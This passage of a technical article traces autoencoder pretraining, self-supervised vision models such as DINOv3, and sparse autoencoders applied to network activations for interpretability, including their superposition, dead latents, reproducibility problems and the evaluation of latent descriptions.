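| 1,000 | 5 | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 82.7% | 83.6% |

The gain fell from more than 8 points to less than 1 as the number of labels rose. In a separate comparison without the shifted copies, it fell from 4.09 points to −0.67. The paper concludes that pretraining hurts when labels are plentiful, but the evidence for harm is weak because the sign of the effect depends on the set-up. An effect close to zero is unsurprising in the last row, because the unlabelled images are the same 50,000 images that the network later sees with labels.

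Paine and colleagues describe their results in terms of the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images, but they kept the number of unlabelled images fixed and lowered the ratio by adding labels. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a network with 5,000 labels per class would have gained from millions more unlabelled images. That situation is closer to the one in which Google's network gained 2 to 3 points.

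Pretraining remained useful when labels were scarce, even with newer techniques available. With 100 labels per class, pretraining alone added 4.09 points, data augmentation 2.67 and dropout 0.59. All three together added 15.86 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains.

On STL-10, pretraining a network to reconstruct 100,000 unlabelled images, 100 for every labelled one, raised accuracy from 62.0% to 65.9%. Randomly changing the colours of the labelled images, which takes only a few lines of code, raised it to 68.5% without any unlabelled data. Combining the two raised it to 70.2%. The best result then known on STL-10, 72.8%, also used the unlabelled images, but to train a network to tell images apart under many distortions rather than to reconstruct them.

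### Reconstruction and recognition

That result points to another possible weakness of the autoencoder, its objective. Squared error weights every pixel equally, whether or not it helps to identify an object. Suppose a photograph shows a cat in front of a large wall. If the reconstruction is off by 0.1 on each of 5,000 wall pixels, the squared error is 50. If it is off by 0.5 on each of the 50 pixels that make up the whiskers, the error is 12.5. Correcting the wall's shade therefore reduces the error more than correcting the whiskers.

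Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this idea with principal component analysis. They ranked the directions in pixel space by how much each contributes to the variation between images. An autoencoder reduces its error fastest by learning the top directions, and their experiments confirmed that it learns these first. They also removed some directions from every image in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and trained a classifier with labels on what was left.

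The classifier reached 45% accuracy when the images kept only the directions of greatest variation, which account for 90% of the total, and 55% when they kept only the directions of least variation, which account for 20%. The directions that matter most for reducing reconstruction error were therefore less useful for recognition than the faint detail that an autoencoder learns last.

The mismatch was much smaller for images without backgrounds, such as handwritten digits, which provided much of the early evidence for pretraining. This may partly explain why the method looked more promising on digits than it later proved on photographs.

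This objection applies less to the 2012 network because its designers whitened the video frames. Whitening makes variation roughly equal across all directions in pixel space, so the wall no longer dominates the reconstruction error. But it also strengthens all fine detail, including the wall's texture, and does not favour the cat.

Balestriero and LeCun also report a problem that whitening would not obviously solve. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet ranged from 50% to almost 90%. These networks score equally well on the training objective, so whether training produces a good one depends on something else, such as the architecture or the starting weights. This also fits the finding that units in the 11-billion-parameter network of 2013 were less selective than those in a smaller one.

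Reconstruction can still produce useful features if the task is chosen well. Balestriero and LeCun proved that hiding parts of the input for the network to fill in can improve the features for recognition, but adding ordinary random noise to every pixel does not. How much hiding helps depends on the shape and size of the hidden parts and on the dataset.

### New objectives for unlabelled data

Researchers kept pretraining networks on unlabelled data but changed the training task. They now usually call this self-supervised learning, because the targets come from the data. The usual account, that supervised learning replaced unsupervised learning, omits this later work.

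Unsupervised pretraining succeeded most clearly in language. A language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in ordinary text, and developers then fine-tune it for particular uses. This follows the 2006 plan on a far larger scale, except that all the layers train together. Siméoni and colleagues explain that text was easier than images because words come from a fixed list, so predicting one is straightforward, whereas images vary continuously.

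For images, one successful alternative was contrastive learning, which does not reconstruct anything. The program makes two altered versions of a photograph, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give them similar vectors while giving other photographs different ones. A common form of the objective is

loss = −log( e^(s₊/τ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ/τ) )

Here s₊ is the similarity between the two versions of the same photograph, the sum covers that pair and the pairs with other photographs, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates these pairs. This is the softmax function again, with "the same photograph" as the correct class. With τ = 1 and similarities of 2 for the matching pair and 1 and 0 for two others, the loss is about 0.41. Raising the matching similarity to 4 reduces the loss to about 0.07.

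The network can ignore the exact shade of the wall because recolouring changes it. The people who choose the alterations therefore determine what the network disregards. Contrastive learning needs no labels, but it relies on more human knowledge about recognition than an autoencoder does.

A related method, self-distillation, trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network that is given a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so this method needs no labels either. Meta's DINO models use it.

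Masked autoencoders stayed closer to the older approach and share its weakness. They hide some patches of an image and reconstruct the missing pixels, which makes them a kind of denoising autoencoder. According to Balestriero and LeCun, their accuracy on ImageNet is about 70% without fine-tuning and 84% with it, and the features were still improving after 1,600 passes through the training images. Later methods predict a network's internal activations for the hidden region instead of the region's pixels, which Siméoni and colleagues say leads to higher-level features.

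Later practice vindicates only part of the work of 2006 to 2012. Learning from unlabelled data before adapting to a task is now standard, but training one layer at a time, reconstructing the whole input and penalising average activity contributed little to the image models that followed.

### Self-supervised vision in 2025 and 2026

DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, is the strongest evidence that unlabelled images can compete with labelled ones. Its largest model has 7 billion parameters, about six times as many as the 2012 network. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) gives DINOv3's training set as LVD-1689M, a collection of about 1.7 billion images. The 2012 network was trained on 10 million video frames.

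Siméoni and colleagues kept the pretrained network frozen and trained only the parts added on top for each task. On ADE20K, which requires assigning every pixel to a class such as "wall" or "tree", the system reached an average intersection over union of 63.0%. On COCO, a test of finding and naming objects, it scored 66.1 out of 100 on a measure based on the area under the precision–recall curve. Both results beat specialised systems fine-tuned for the task. In 2012, by contrast, Google's team fine-tuned every layer to get its 15.8%.

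DINOv3 classifies whole images about as well as models that learned from captions, and Siméoni and colleagues report that self-supervised learning has caught up with supervised learning on ImageNet. DINOv3's clearest lead is in tasks that need detail about each part of an image. Captions and class labels help less with these tasks, perhaps because they contain little information about where things are.

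Human choices still affect the data. Siméoni and colleagues used automatic methods to select a varied collection, rather than sampling at random as the 2012 team had, and mixed in images from ImageNet, which people had gathered by category. They say that finding useful images in an unlabelled collection is one of the main difficulties of training at this scale. Another difficulty was that the features for individual patches got worse during long training runs in models with more than about 300 million parameters, and the team had to add an extra term to the objective to prevent this.

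Labels and captions remain important. *RADIO1D* (2026) reports that DINOv3 does poorly at reading text in images, and that many vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL, use SigLIP 2 instead. SigLIP 2 learned from more than 40 billion images paired with text, according to Siméoni and colleagues. *PoseBench* (November 2026) still describes training on class labels as a strong baseline.

The methods are also merging. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that SigLIP 2's training adds self-distillation and prediction of masked regions to text supervision. Even pixel targets are still used. AIMv2, examined in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), was trained to generate raw pixel patches along with text.

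## Training sparse autoencoders on a network's activations

When researchers returned to sparse autoencoders, they trained them on the activations of an already trained network to explain that network. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces this gradual return from word vectors in 2018, through language models in 2019 and 2021, to the work that made the method popular in 2023.

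Le and colleagues searched the units of one layer for one that responded to cats. The newer method first learns a large set of directions in a layer, and researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why this might help. One unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The same layer could still contain a direction that responds only to cats.

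### Superposition in a two-unit layer

One explanation for such mixed units is superposition, in which a layer's features are overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three directions 120° apart. Suppose these three represent a cat, a car and a tree. The table shows the layer's activations when an image contains one of them at strength 1.

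| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Scores of the three latents | Latents after rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.97 | 0.26 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Tree | 0.26 | −0.97 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Unit 1 has positive activations for cats and trees, and unit 2 for cats and cars, so neither unit responds to only one thing. A sparse autoencoder with three latents can separate them. Each latent's encoder weights equal the direction for cats, cars or trees. For a car, the cat latent's score is 0.71 × (−0.97) + 0.71 × 0.26 = −0.5. This is interference, an unwanted response from overlapping directions. Rectification sets it to zero, and only the car latent stays active. The decoder then multiplies each latent's activation by its direction and recovers the original pair of activations.

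The trick fails when several features occur together. An image with both a cat and a car gives the activations (−0.26, 0.97). The cat and car latents then each activate at 0.5, so they identify the right objects but at half their true strength. If all three objects appear, their directions cancel and both units are at zero, the same as for an empty image.

Superposition therefore helps only when features are rare. If each of the three objects appears independently in 1% of images, about 3% of images contain at least one of them, but only about 0.03% contain two or more. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) quantify the interference between two features by multiplying the overlap between their directions by the average product of their latents' activations. If cats and cars never appear in the same image, that product is zero and the overlap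 between their directions does no harm.

Elhage's team showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with rectified outputs. When the features were usually active, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. But the team cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

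### Why not make the network itself sparse?

Researchers before 2012 built sparsity into the network that processed the images. Bricken's team also tried this with language models, including some that were so sparse that only one unit in a layer could be active at a time. Allowing only one active unit rules out superposition, but the units were still polysemantic.

They explain this with a layer that has a single on–off unit. Four features, A to D, occur equally often, one at a time, and each is followed by a different word. The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct word. If the unit turns on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess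 between two words, but the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic unit.

An autoencoder's squared error does not necessarily have this bias, which is one reason to train the network normally and look for sparse directions afterwards.

### The modern procedure

For a language model, the procedure usually runs as follows:

1. Run the trained network on a large amount of text. For each token (a word or part of a word), record the vector of activations x at one chosen layer.
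2. Train an autoencoder to reconstruct these vectors, with more latents than x has dimensions.
3. For each latent, collect text that activates it and write a description of what the text has in common.
4. Change the latent's activation inside the original network and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version of the autoencoder:

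h = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼ

J = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ hⱼ ‖dⱼ‖

Here h is the vector of latent activations, dⱼ is the direction that latent j adds to the reconstruction x̂, and J is averaged over the tokens. The last term is an L1 penalty with each activation weighted by the length of its direction. Unlike in the 2012 objective, halving the activations and doubling the lengths of the directions does not reduce the penalty.

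An L1 penalty is meant to switch off unneeded latents, but it also weakens the needed ones. Suppose one latent has a direction of length 1 and should be active at strength a. Training minimises (a − h)² + λh, where h is the latent's actual strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. This is smallest at h = a − λ/2, so with λ = 1, a latent that should have a strength of 4 has a strength of 3.5.

The top-k rule avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, scores of 4, 3, 1 and −2 become 4, 3, 0 and 0. But a latent with a positive score can then stay at zero simply because others scored higher, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out.

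### Old and new compared

| | Ng's recipe | Autoencoders on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels | Activations of a trained network |
| Purpose | Features for a later task | An explanation of the network |
| Hidden layer | Sigmoid units, often about as many as pixels | Rectified latents, up to 256 per input dimension in Bricken's study |
| Decoder | Sigmoid | Linear |
| Sparsity | KL target for each unit's average | L1 penalty, or exactly k latents per input |
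| Quiet units | The KL target pushes them up | Need a separate remedy |
| Usual test | Accuracy of a classifier | Descriptions, interventions and reconstruction |

Dead latents became a bigger problem without the KL target. A rectified latent has zero slope when inactive, so one that is inactive on every input receives no gradient, and ordinary training cannot revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match inputs the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 latents in their main autoencoder were dead, and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million.

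Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Of these latents, 2%, 35% and 65% respectively were dead, so the largest autoencoder had only about 12 million in use. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a better remedy for top-k autoencoders. An extra term in the objective trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed, and almost none were dead by the end of training.

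Adding latents to an autoencoder makes them more specific, an effect called feature splitting. Bricken's smallest autoencoder, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The autoencoder with 4,096 latents had three. In Templeton's study, the smallest autoencoder had one latent for San Francisco, the middle-sized one had two, and the largest had eleven. Something similar happened in 2011, when the Stanford group's larger autoencoders learned whole digits instead of pen strokes.

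Width also determines which rare concepts get a latent. Templeton's team checked whether individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latents, and compared this with how often their names occurred in text. To have its own latent, a concept had to occur with a frequency of at least roughly one divided by the number of live latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion live latents.

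### From a small language model to Claude

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of two small, openly available models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads and adds to. It has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger.

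To score thousands of latents, the team automated the process with a language model, which reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description. The model then uses the description to predict the latent's activation on other text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The team scored 150 directions from each of several methods. In the early layers, latents scored far higher than single dimensions, random directions, or directions from principal or independent component analysis. By layer 4 they scored about the same as directions from independent component analysis, and in the last layer they showed hardly any improvement.

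The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one autoencoder, listed in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 was for the letter W and words starting with it. A score of −0.11 means the description was useless for prediction.

The causal test, which was more distinctive, had the model complete sentences like "Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is a name from earlier in the text. The researchers ran the model on a second version of the sentence with a different name, then copied latents' activations from that run into the first, a few at a time. Moving the model's prediction toward the new name took fewer changes with latents than with principal components. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. Sparser autoencoders, however, reconstructed the activations less accurately,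 so copying their latents could not move the prediction as far.

Anthropic's first study used an even simpler language model, with one layer of 512 units between its input and output stages. Bricken's team trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from this layer. One of the team then rated a small sample of 162 latents and units without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, not just the top. On a scale where a score above 8 meant "quite interpretable", the median was 12 for latents and 0 for units, so he could not even guess what the typical unit represented.

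The team also studied a few latents in detail. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the text. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens that activated the latent, 98% of those that activated it strongly, and 25% of those that activated it most weakly. The latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with a simple test for Arabic characters. It missed some Arabic tokens, including a common prefix, but another latent responded to those. No single unit in the network was equivalent to this latent, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

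Setting the Arabic latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic. To test how much the latents captured together, the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. On a scale where 0% is the model's performance with the layer switched off and 100% is its normal performance, the model scored 79% with the reconstruction, or 94.5% when the autoencoder had 131,072 latents. Some latents had no clear meaning, so these scores don't measure how much of the layer people understand.

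Templeton's team moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Their best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Because it responds to both text and images, it is closer to the Halle Berry cell than to the 2012 cat unit, which received only pixels. When the team held the latent at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

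One latent was active on errors in computer code, such as misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid input, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Increasing its activation made the model invent an error message for correct code. Decreasing it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. This last effect is hard to explain if the latent only marks unusual text.

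In a random sample of these latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in any earlier layer, so the latents were not simply copies of units. The set was incomplete, though. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder.

### Back to vision

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the network with the cat-and-car unit. Researchers had already studied its curve detectors, units that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but had found none for some orientations. Gorton found latents for some of these missing orientations, so the network did represent those curves, even though a search through its individual units could not find them.

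The idea also works in later layers and newer networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports latents that each have a single meaning in models that combine images and text. For image networks, researchers usually train the autoencoder on one activation vector per image patch, so they can see where in an image a latent is active and how strongly.

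Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the 768-dimensional patch activations of a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The reconstruction explained 99.8% of the variance. Several latents matched parts of an aircraft, such as the struts between a biplane's wings or the windows of business jets. Despite the accurate reconstruction, others had more than one meaning. One responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but also to the area around their engines.

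### Latents in random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* raises serious doubts about the scores behind many of these results. If latents from an untrained network score similarly, a high score cannot show that the original network learned anything.

A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder trained on those activations can learn a latent for the word "file". A language model can easily describe this latent correctly, but the description is about the text rather than anything the network learned.

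Bricken's team had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their trained model. The autoencoder trained on the shuffled model had many latents for single tokens, and others that the team could not sensibly describe. They concluded that the trained network had a richer structure than the text alone. They judged the latents by eye, which can reveal differences in kind that an average score hides.

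Causal tests answer the objection better. The autoencoder trains only on activations at one layer, and its objective does not account for how later layers use them. If lowering the code-error latent removes the effect of an error from Claude's output, the match between the latent's description and its effect cannot come from the text statistics of that layer alone. However, this answer covers only tested latents, and the three largest autoencoders contain tens of millions of untested ones.

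### Different latents from different runs

If latents were the network's real parts, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When autoencoders with 131,000 latents were trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than those with the top-k rule at the same level of sparsity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that autoencoders can behave alike without having reproducible features.

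Bricken's results look more encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained two language models from different random starts and an autoencoder on each. The median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other autoencoder was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the best matches between units. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the studies used different measures and Bricken's autoencoders had about a thirtieth as many latents. Feature splitting could account for part of the disagreement, since two wide autoencoders may both cover base64 text but divide it differently without either being wrong.

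*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every cat in the data sat on a sofa, one latent for "cat on sofa" would reconstruct the activations as well as two, and more sparsely. The evidence seems to best fit Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that a set of latents is a useful way of dividing up a layer's activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

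### Weak results on practical tasks

A division of the activations could still be useful without being unique. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and others tested this with probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a network's activations. They expected latents to help when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. Probes trained on latents sometimes did better on a single dataset, but they had no consistent advantage over probes trained on the raw activations.

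Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar disappointment in March 2025. Ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than latents did, and the team said it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The two results are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda worked on both. Anthropic's team continued with the general approach, and its 2025 work on circuit tracing uses close relatives of the sparse autoencoder to follow the steps a language model takes to reach an answer.

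A probe needs labels for a concept that someone has already thought of. One of Bricken's three base64 latents at first seemed to follow no rule, but the team eventually noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode readable text, a concept nobody would have collected labels for. Sparse autoencoders therefore look more useful for discovering what a network represents than for detecting something known in advance.

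### Hidden polysemanticity and redundancy

Most evaluations give every latent equal weight, although a few latents account for a disproportionate share of the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, sampled over 28,000 latents from more than 600 autoencoders and ranked them by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. The top ten latents, out of thousands, typically accounted for 7.8% of the total.

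For each sampled latent, a language model wrote a description and then used it to rank three new inputs by activation. Random guessing would give the correct order a sixth of the time. The model ranked the inputs correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This small difference appeared in about two-thirds of the autoencoders, and it was not statistically significant in two of the seven designs. The most dominant latents are therefore no easier to describe than the others, and probably slightly harder.

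The finding about redundancy is clearer. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity between their decoder directions was above 0.7. The most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times its expected share of redundant pairings. In one pair, the first latent responded to "the" and the second to possessives such as "whose". In the sample, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common. Yet adding either direction to the network raised the same prediction by a similar amount. The autoencoder had split one effect between two latents according to context, so anyone who read only the text that activates them would take them for separate features.

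Geometry also limits what a single latent can detect. A rectified latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. Zhang and colleagues prove that one latent can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates all the concept's examples from everything else. If the activations for tabby cats lie in the middle of those for other cats, no single latent can respond to every tabby without also responding to other cats, though several latents together sometimes can. The same restriction applies to the original network's units, so replacing them with latents gives a better choice of directions but does not remove the restriction.

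### The problems of 2012 again

Le and colleagues chose the best unit from roughly 125,000. An autoencoder with 34 million latents gives researchers far more to choose from, and it would be surprising if none of them seemed to respond to bridges. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the Arabic latent and others because they were easy to analyse, and Sharma chose eight latents for testing partly because they were easy to interpret. The better studies now add random samples. Templeton's team compared 100 random latents with 100 random units and found that the latents were easier to describe and more specific.

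Judging a latent by its top images is still common and can still mislead. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) studied latents in the image-processing parts of two models that handle pictures and text. The usual method is to show a language model the five images that activate a latent most and ask what they share. For one latent, the language model answered that they showed a bird on a branch among blossoms, but the latent seems to have responded to the branches.

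Their alternative uses no example images. They gave the model a blank white picture, added the latent's direction to the activations, and prompted it to describe the picture. For the same latent, the resulting description was of a dense cluster of thin branches with small dark berries. The team then examined the 300 latents with the largest difference between the two methods on one of the scores. When they supplied the top images with a heat map of the latent's activation, 125 descriptions of a background turned into descriptions of an animal. Hiding everything except the active patches reduced this to about 20. These 300 latents were extreme cases, so the rate among all latents is presumably lower.

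Steering was weaker when Ferrando and colleagues generated new pictures from each description and checked whether the pictures activated the latent more than random photographs did. For one of the models, Gemma 3, descriptions from steering passed 67.5% of these comparisons, while descriptions from top images with heat maps passed 79.1%. Using both methods together raised this to 83.8%, so the researchers recommend combining them.

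Causal tests are the clearest improvement on 2012, when the team never tested the effect of removing the cat unit. These tests need careful controls, because replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction already disturbs the network slightly. Sharma compared suppressing a chosen latent with suppressing a random one and with passing the activations through the autoencoder without suppressing any latent. But the test used only the 50 patches that activated each latent most, so it cannot measure how much the aircraft classifier relies on that latent in ordinary photographs.
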